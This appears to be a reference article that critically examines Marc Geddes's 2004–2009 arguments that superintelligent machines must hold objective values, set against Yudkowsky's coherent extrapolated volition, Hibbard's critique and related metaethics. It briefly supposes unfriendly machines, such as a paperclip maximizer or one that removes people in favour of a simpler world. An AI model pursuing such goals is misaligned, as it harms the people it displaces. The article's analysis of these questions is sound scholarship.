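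Conway and Kochen invited a stronger reading. They described their talk of free particles as deliberately provocative, and wrote of particles "continually making their own decisions." They also denied that this freedom is mere randomness, arguing that separated particles can give matching free responses, and they suspected that it ultimately explains human free will. *Quantum Mechanics* (2010) objects that experimenters actively make choices, whereas particles are at most free in the passive sense that their responses aren't predetermined. Even if Conway and Kochen are right about the source of human freedom, a brain could deliberate without its parts deliberating, just as it can remember without its atoms remembering.

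Geddes also left out the theorem's condition that experimenters choose freely. Conway and Kochen assume this and concede that nobody can prove it. A universe in which everything, including the choice of experiment, was predetermined would be logically possible, though they found it unbelievable.

If particles were moral agents, a paperclip-making machine, a rock and a brain would all have whatever morality particles have, because all three are made of particles. Intelligence would make no difference. This would conflict with Geddes's heuristics argument, in the same post, that morality emerges as intelligence rises past a threshold.

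The fourth argument also fits badly with the first, in which Geddes denied that volition is the foundation of mind because nobody can act on it without cognition. In the fourth, volition is "a *fundamental* (exists even at the microscopic level) property of reality," and particles exercise it without a brain. Geddes could say that volition is basic to the universe while minds depend on something more, but then he would have to explain how a particle acts on its volition without thinking. If volition were fundamental to reality, that would seem to favor Yudkowsky's starting point over Geddes's.

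### The combined argument

Geddes ended the post by combining the four arguments. He reasoned that the link between predictions and values is not a matter of volition, so it must depend on the objective laws of cognition. A mind's ability to make correct value judgments would therefore go along with its ability to predict. He also argued that because brains consist of particles, and particles are moral agents, objective moral laws are part of how every brain works. He concluded that the value judgments in his heuristics argument must be objective too.

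Geddes uses each of his arguments to fill a gap in another, so they don't reinforce each other the way independent witnesses' reports of the same event can. The laws of cognition and the Free Will Theorem are supposed to supply the objectivity that the heuristics argument lacks. But laws that hold for every brain can produce cruel judgments as well as kind ones, and undetermined particles don't make judgments.

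The combination adds the claim that better prediction brings better values. The poisoner is a counterexample, because more accurate figures for the two drugs would only make the murder more likely to succeed. Geddes also speaks of "correct" value judgments, which presupposes the standard of correctness he set out to prove.

### What volition cannot settle

Geddes was right that something besides volition has to determine how volition counts. Before an AI can find out what humanity would decide, its programmers have to choose whose minds to model, how far to extrapolate them, and how to weigh a few people's strong wishes against many people's weak ones. The programmers can't base these choices on humanity's extrapolated wishes, because the AI can't work out those wishes until they have made the choices.

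Yudkowsky knew this and wrote that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision" and "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." His solution was to let the procedure revise itself. Defining wisdom as whatever a wiser version of you would call wisdom would be circular, but an AI could ask what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, put the same question to that improved self, and continue until the answer stopped changing. The programmers would need a starting procedure good enough to correct its own mistakes, not a perfect one.

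Yudkowsky favored starting points that would be easy to undo. Some people would prefer an AI that extrapolated each person separately and gave everyone their own wish. He replied that a collective procedure could later switch to that arrangement, but the individual one could not switch back. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge," who could approve or reject the predicted outcome but not edit it.

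Revision doesn't remove all of the programmers' influence. Yudkowsky admitted that different starting procedures might settle on different final ones, each best by its own standards. He could accept this if the result was a "Nice Place to Live," but somebody has to judge what is nice. Christian Rovner, who questioned him about the proposal, worried that 80% of extrapolated humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real possibility but still refused to write in a list of inalienable rights, because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong and thought that writing one in would amount to taking over the world.

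Yudkowsky chose CEV out of fairness, caution about his own judgment and unwillingness to rule over others. He brought these moral commitments to the design, so CEV does not rest on volition alone. But they may be only his own values, or widely shared human ones. Geddes would need a further argument to show that they are objective, let alone that every intelligent machine would have them.

Four months after Geddes's post, Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, identified a related gap in CEV. It relies on a very capable machine to discover humanity's values, but Yudkowsky had not specified what values would guide the machine while it was becoming capable. Hibbard thought efficient intelligence requires learning from rewards, and someone has to decide what to reward. He also thought the essence of intelligence is predicting the future in order to serve one's values,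 which is close to Geddes's second argument. But he wanted designers to choose those values, and proposed long-term human happiness, rather than inferring that intelligence supplies the right ones.

Hibbard doubted that humanity's extrapolated wishes would converge, since any prediction covers a range of possible futures. Yudkowsky planned for the AI to shut down in that case, but Hibbard pointed out that this would not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Hibbard also objected that Yudkowsky mocked the idea of learning values from human expressions but did not explain how his own system would recognize what people want. Yudkowsky had suggested detailed models of people's minds, but left the technical side out of his paper. Hibbard's complaint that CEV assumes a "final" state of human history is less convincing, because Yudkowsky did not expect humanity to use CEV forever and hoped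 it would provide "a breathing space to grow up."

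## How did Geddes rebuild his theory in 2008?

In 2008 Geddes put the physics of free will aside and rebuilt his theory around knowledge. He drew up a scheme of everything people can know, used it to argue that the best reasoning works by analogy, and concluded that all values are forms of beauty. The new theory went further than the old ones because it implied that a machine without the right values could not reason well.

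### A map of all knowledge

Geddes called his March 2008 scheme the Mathematico-Cognition Reality Theory, or MCRT. It is an ontology, a set of categories that he hoped was general enough to translate a concept from any field into the terms of any other. He placed each field on three axes with three positions each, which gives 27 domains.

The first axis divides subject matter into physics (material things), teleology (goals and values) and mathematics (knowledge itself). On the second axis, "Platonic" covers abstractions that never change, "cognition" covers systems that turn inputs into outputs, and "artifact" covers particular objects. Geddes adapted the third axis from the philosopher Charles Peirce. "Independent" concerns what a thing is in itself, "relative" concerns its effects on other things, and "mediating" concerns how one thing represents or appears to another. Engineering, for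 example, falls under physics, artifact and relative, because engineers care about what particular material objects do.

Geddes also ranked the positions from general to particular. Mathematics comes above teleology and teleology above physics; Platonic comes above cognition and cognition above artifact; mediating comes above relative and relative above independent. He expected each higher field to include and supersede the lower ones. In these three rows of the scheme, rank rises from left to right:

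| | Independent | Relative | Mediating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, cognition | Symbolic logic | Probability theory, including Bayesian inference | Reflective reasoning, including analogy |
| Teleology, Platonic | Virtue ethics | Morality, including utilitarianism | Aesthetics |
| Physics, Platonic | Particle physics, including the Standard Model | Mechanics, including Newton's | Field theory, including relativity |

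Geddes's case against Bayes in this paper comes entirely from the top row. He ranked Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities, above symbolic logic and considered it more powerful. Analogy is one place higher, so he predicted that it would prove more powerful than Bayesian inference. He called this a testable hypothesis but did not compare the two methods on any problem.

The physics row is a reason to distrust the ranking. Geddes put Newton's mechanics above the Standard Model, the modern theory of elementary particles, so Newton's theory should include the newer one. Physicists hold the reverse, because Newton's laws are an approximation that works for large, slow objects and fails for particles. Geddes took his evidence from mathematics, where he ranked category theory above algebra and algebra above combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging. Category theory is more abstract,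 but mathematicians still need combinatorics to solve counting problems.

Much also depends on where Geddes chose to put each field. An analogy relates one thing to another, so he could have put analogy under "relative" beside Bayesian inference, and the prediction would have disappeared. He also gave no rule for comparing a field that is higher on one axis with one that is higher on another, so 162 of the 351 possible pairs of domains are unranked.

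The row on values is the relevant one for his moral theory. Aesthetics ranks above morality there, so by the same reasoning beauty should include right and wrong. Geddes did not draw this conclusion in March, but by August it was central to his theory. The March paper also describes teleology as sorting things into good and bad "relative to agents," which is hard to reconcile with the universal values he announced later.

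### The missing formula

In his ten ideas of 30 August, Geddes claimed to have something better than a ranking, a simple formula from category theory that gives the "semantic distance" between any two concepts. He also claimed that Bayes' theorem is a special case of this formula. Category theory is the branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them. Its connection with analogy is reasonable, since an analogy also maps one structure to another. Comparing an atom to the solar system, for example, maps the nucleus to the sun and the electrons to the planets, and the comparison is useful to the extent that the relations on one side also hold on the other.

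Mathematicians can express Bayesian inference in the language of category theory too, but this doesn't make it a kind of analogy. To show that it is, Geddes would have needed to write down his formula and derive Bayes' theorem from it. He did neither in the list, and no other known text of his contains the formula.

A year later, other members of the Everything List questioned him about it. Geddes (2009) argued in *Bayes Destroyed?* that Bayesian inference resembles algebra, which cannot be used to reason fully about itself because of Gödel's theorem, whereas analogy resembles set theory and category theory, which can. Bruno Marchal replied that Gödel's theorem also limits set theory. Brent Meeker cited Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from basic requirements for how a rational person adjusts beliefs. Geddes accepted that Bayesian inference is best for making predictions,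 but said that explanation also involves fitting different models together.

Meeker accepted one of Geddes's points, that people need concepts before they can assign probabilities to anything. Meeker then asked what degree of belief analogy gives to the statement that burning fossil fuel causes global warming. Geddes answered that analogy measures similarity and that "it remains to be seen how to convert this to probabilities." But a formula that has Bayes' theorem as a special case would already make that conversion. His answer suggests that in 2009 he did not have the formula he had described in 2008.

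He had also said that the formula solved the problem of goal stability, which is how to ensure that a machine keeps its goals while it rewrites itself. Even if it worked, such a formula would protect whatever goals the machine started with, even if its only goal was to make paperclips.

### From entropy to beauty

Geddes offered the ten ideas as speculation, but he had argued for some of them a month earlier, in his 29 July post *Intelligence, Aesthetics and Bayesianism: Game over!* The post survives in full in a reply by Tom Caylor (2008), a theist who agreed that nature is primarily beautiful.

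The moral argument begins with entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, which was very low when the universe began and has risen ever since. Geddes took this as evidence that the universe optimizes, pushing toward some results rather than others. He thought that a universe with an overall direction must have terminal values, and that all of them are special cases of beauty. He called the idea that disorder is the purpose "ludicrous."

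Entropy can rise without anything pushing it. Suppose someone lays out 100 coins heads up and shakes the tray. Before long about half will show tails, even though nothing is aiming for that result, because there is only one way for all the coins to show heads and about 10²⁹ ways for exactly half of them to. Entropy rises because systems drift toward the results that chance nearly always produces, whereas optimizing means reaching results that would almost never happen by chance.

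Geddes was right that the universe's orderly beginning needs explaining. Yudkowsky admits in *a priori* that he does not know why the universe is orderly. But an unexplained beginning is not evidence of a purpose, let alone of beauty. Geddes pointed out in July that complexity has grown along with entropy, but many physicists expect entropy to keep rising until the universe is nearly uniform and almost nothing happens in it, which would be a strange outcome if the universe's purpose were beauty.

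His other argument for beauty relies on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. Infinitely many theories fit any finite set of observations, so a reasoner has to favor some before seeing the evidence. Scientists favor the simple ones. Geddes held that this means favoring elegant theories, which is an aesthetic judgment. If so, every mind that learns successfully already values beauty. This resembles his 2005 argument that problem-solving relies on value judgments, but it is more specific about which judgment every reasoner has to make.

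In July he added that if values were only subjective, physical laws could not have worked before there were minds to hold values. This argument confuses the laws with the method of discovering them. A preference for simple descriptions can help people work out how planets orbit, but the planets were orbiting long before anyone had that preference.

He was on firmer ground about Bayesian inference, which needs starting probabilities, called priors. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, the rule is:

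New odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

The rule doesn't determine the old odds. Brent Meeker (2008), in *Re: Regarding Aesthetics*, replied that Bayesian inference "does inherently favor simplicity" nonetheless. For example, suppose a coin lands heads five times in ten tosses. Hypothesis A is that the coin is fair, and hypothesis B is that it has some unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely. The exact sequence of tosses has a probability of 1 in 1,024 under A and 1 in 2,772 under B, because B gives more probability to lopsided results that did not occur. Someone who started with even odds would now favor the fair coin by about 2.7 to 1, without any added preference for simple hypotheses.

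Priors are still necessary. Someone who was 90% sure of B before the tosses would still be 77% sure of it afterward. The calculation also depends on treating every bias as equally likely, which is another prior. Geddes objected that there is more than one measure of complexity, and Meeker answered that he had never claimed to solve every problem.

A LessWrong post, *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, supports Geddes here. "The 256th prime" is a short description of the number 1,619, but only in a language that can express the idea of a prime. People therefore must choose a language before measuring simplicity, and the post says this choice is "ultimately" a matter of taste.

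Yudkowsky explained the razor's success differently, attributing it in *a priori* to "a low-entropy universe in which there are short explanations to be found." On this account, preferring simple theories relies on an assumption about the world that has worked so far. Another member of the Everything List, Günther Greindl (2008), circulated the abstract of a paper by Cain Todd, who suspected that many supposedly aesthetic judgments in science are really judgments about truth. *Occam's Razor* (2016) is more skeptical and doubts that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

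Even if Occam's razor is a matter of taste, it is a taste in descriptions, not in the things they describe. The elegance of the germ theory of disease doesn't make cholera beautiful. A burglar who sees a dark house, an empty driveway and a week's mail on the step prefers the simpler explanation, that the family is away, to the idea that they have hidden the car and are sitting in the dark, and this preference helps him rob them.

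Geddes's problem is worse if the taste for simplicity applies to outcomes. An empty universe has a much shorter description than one full of people, so a machine that preferred a simple world would have a reason to get rid of them. Geddes could reply that beauty involves more than simplicity, but Occam's razor supports only a preference for simplicity, so he would need a separate argument that every reasoner values the other parts of beauty.

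Another list member, Kim Jones, asked in July how something as "plastic" as beauty could have a terminal value that two people share. Geddes replied the next day that intelligence has more to do with art than with mathematics and recommended painting and music. He did not explain how people who disagree about paintings, let alone people and machines, would come to agree.

### What the superintelligence tells Yudkowsky

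Geddes restated the theory as fiction on 1 September. In the story, the Yudkowsky character suggests that morality is coherent extrapolated volition, but the superintelligence tells him he is wrong and repeats the argument from entropy. The character then guesses that the universe is optimizing for liberty, and learns that its purpose is to create beauty.

His best objection is that he might find "create beauty" written on a stone tablet in the sky and still have no reason to obey it. The superintelligence answers that he already has this value and needs no persuading, because he could not set sensible priors without "an embryonic notion of 'beauty.'" This is a better reply than the appeal to entropy, because the superintelligence at least tries to connect the universal value to what a mind cares about. But an embryonic notion of beauty is far from a complete morality, so it only weakly supports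 the verdict that unfriendly superintelligence "was a chimera."

The character objects that nobody can teach morality to a rock. The superintelligence agrees but calls this irrelevant, because a rock can't think. It explains that intelligence is "a sub-problem of the value system," and that a general intelligence can work only if its Friendliness theory is right.

In 2004, Geddes still expected designers to adjust a mind's particular goals, and a designer who did this badly might build a capable machine with poor morals. In the 2008 version, the same designer would build a machine that can't think properly, which is a much less frightening mistake. Making a machine friendly would still take work, but that work would be part of making it intelligent, not a separate safety problem.

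The change also removed a way to explain clever, cruel people. In 2004 Geddes could say that their goals blur their view of goodness, but the 2008 theory has no such component. If good reasoning requires the right values, he had to explain how cruel people reason as well as they do, and neither the list nor the dialogue addresses this.

### Why obey a law of the universe?

The stone tablet came from Yudkowsky. On 6 July 2008, eight weeks before the ten ideas, he had posted *Is Morality Given?*, an argument between two characters. Subhan thinks morality is a kind of preference, and Obert thinks it holds regardless of what anyone prefers. Yudkowsky warned that neither character represented his position.

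Subhan starts from an old problem with basing morality on God, which is that a person can still ask why it is right to obey God's commands. Subhan argues that the same question arises for any outside authority, whether someone finds it "in the trends of the universe or in the structure of logic," and that following it would still be that person's own decision. Geddes went on to look for universal values in two similar places, the rise of entropy and the requirements of successful reasoning.

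Subhan also finds it suspicious that love and happiness should happen to be good under a morality independent of humans, since natural selection produced them in humans for unrelated reasons. Geddes could answer that human tastes are partial versions of universal beauty. But then he would have to show that universal beauty includes kindness, which neither entropy nor Occam's razor involves.

Subhan imagines the Space Cannibals, aliens who keep their promises but enjoy killing, to show that reasoning need not lead to human morality. No fact or argument would convince them that murder is wrong. Obert doubts that such a species is possible, and Subhan replies that a mind is a physical device, so for any mind that values something there could be another that values the opposite. Geddes's theory gives no reason why aliens couldn't use Occam's razor, do excellent physics and admire elegant proofs,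 yet still kill people for fun, though the example doesn't prove that such aliens could exist.

Obert has a good reply about preference. If a pill made him want to commit murder, murder would still be wrong. He can also ask why anyone should follow human preferences, just as Subhan asks why anyone should follow the universe.

Yudkowsky gave his own answer in *The Meaning of Right*, which he posted on 29 July, the date of Geddes's "Game over!" message. He compares rightness to a remainder. A group of 17 objects leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and this is a fact about the group even though no physical "2" label is attached to it. Similarly, he argues, "right" refers to the result of an enormous calculation that includes whether everyone survived, how many people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and the moral arguments that would change a person's mind. The pill would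 therefore make Obert want something else without changing what is right.

This view is more objective than the one Geddes gave his Yudkowsky character, who says he was a libertarian because morality is grounded in volition. But it still doesn't guarantee that machines will act morally. A machine that doesn't perform the calculation has no reason to act on the result, just as a machine can run without ever dividing by 5.

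Yudkowsky came closer to Geddes's subject in *By Which It May Be Judged* (2012), where he allows that a mathematical proof can be elegant even if no conscious being ever sees it. Rewiring his brain to enjoy proofs containing many vowels would not make those proofs elegant. He says the same of morality. A paperclip-making machine wouldn't be mistaken about what is right, because it would be working out which actions lead to more paperclips. He also quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of terminal values, which includes beauty and aesthetic experience alongside life, knowledge, love, freedom and many others. Geddes's theory requires all of these to be forms of beauty, which he asserted but did not try to show.

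One weakness in Yudkowsky's account is its use of the word "we." A commenter on the 2012 essay worried that people's moral intuitions may differ too much to form a single calculation. If so, two people arguing about what is right may be talking about different things. If Geddes's theory were true, it would avoid this problem, since every mind would share the same basic value.

### Where the record stops

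One post in the series of three that ended with the dialogue is unidentified. It may be the "Game over!" message of 29 July, which makes the same arguments about entropy and Occam's razor, but Geddes doesn't mention a series in it. He dated an outline of the 27 domains to December 2007, but that outline is missing.

His latest known writing is the August 2009 exchange about Bayes. Searches for his two websites, a later blog and accounts on other forums found nothing. It is therefore unknown whether he ever produced the formula or continued to believe that an unfriendly superintelligence is impossible.
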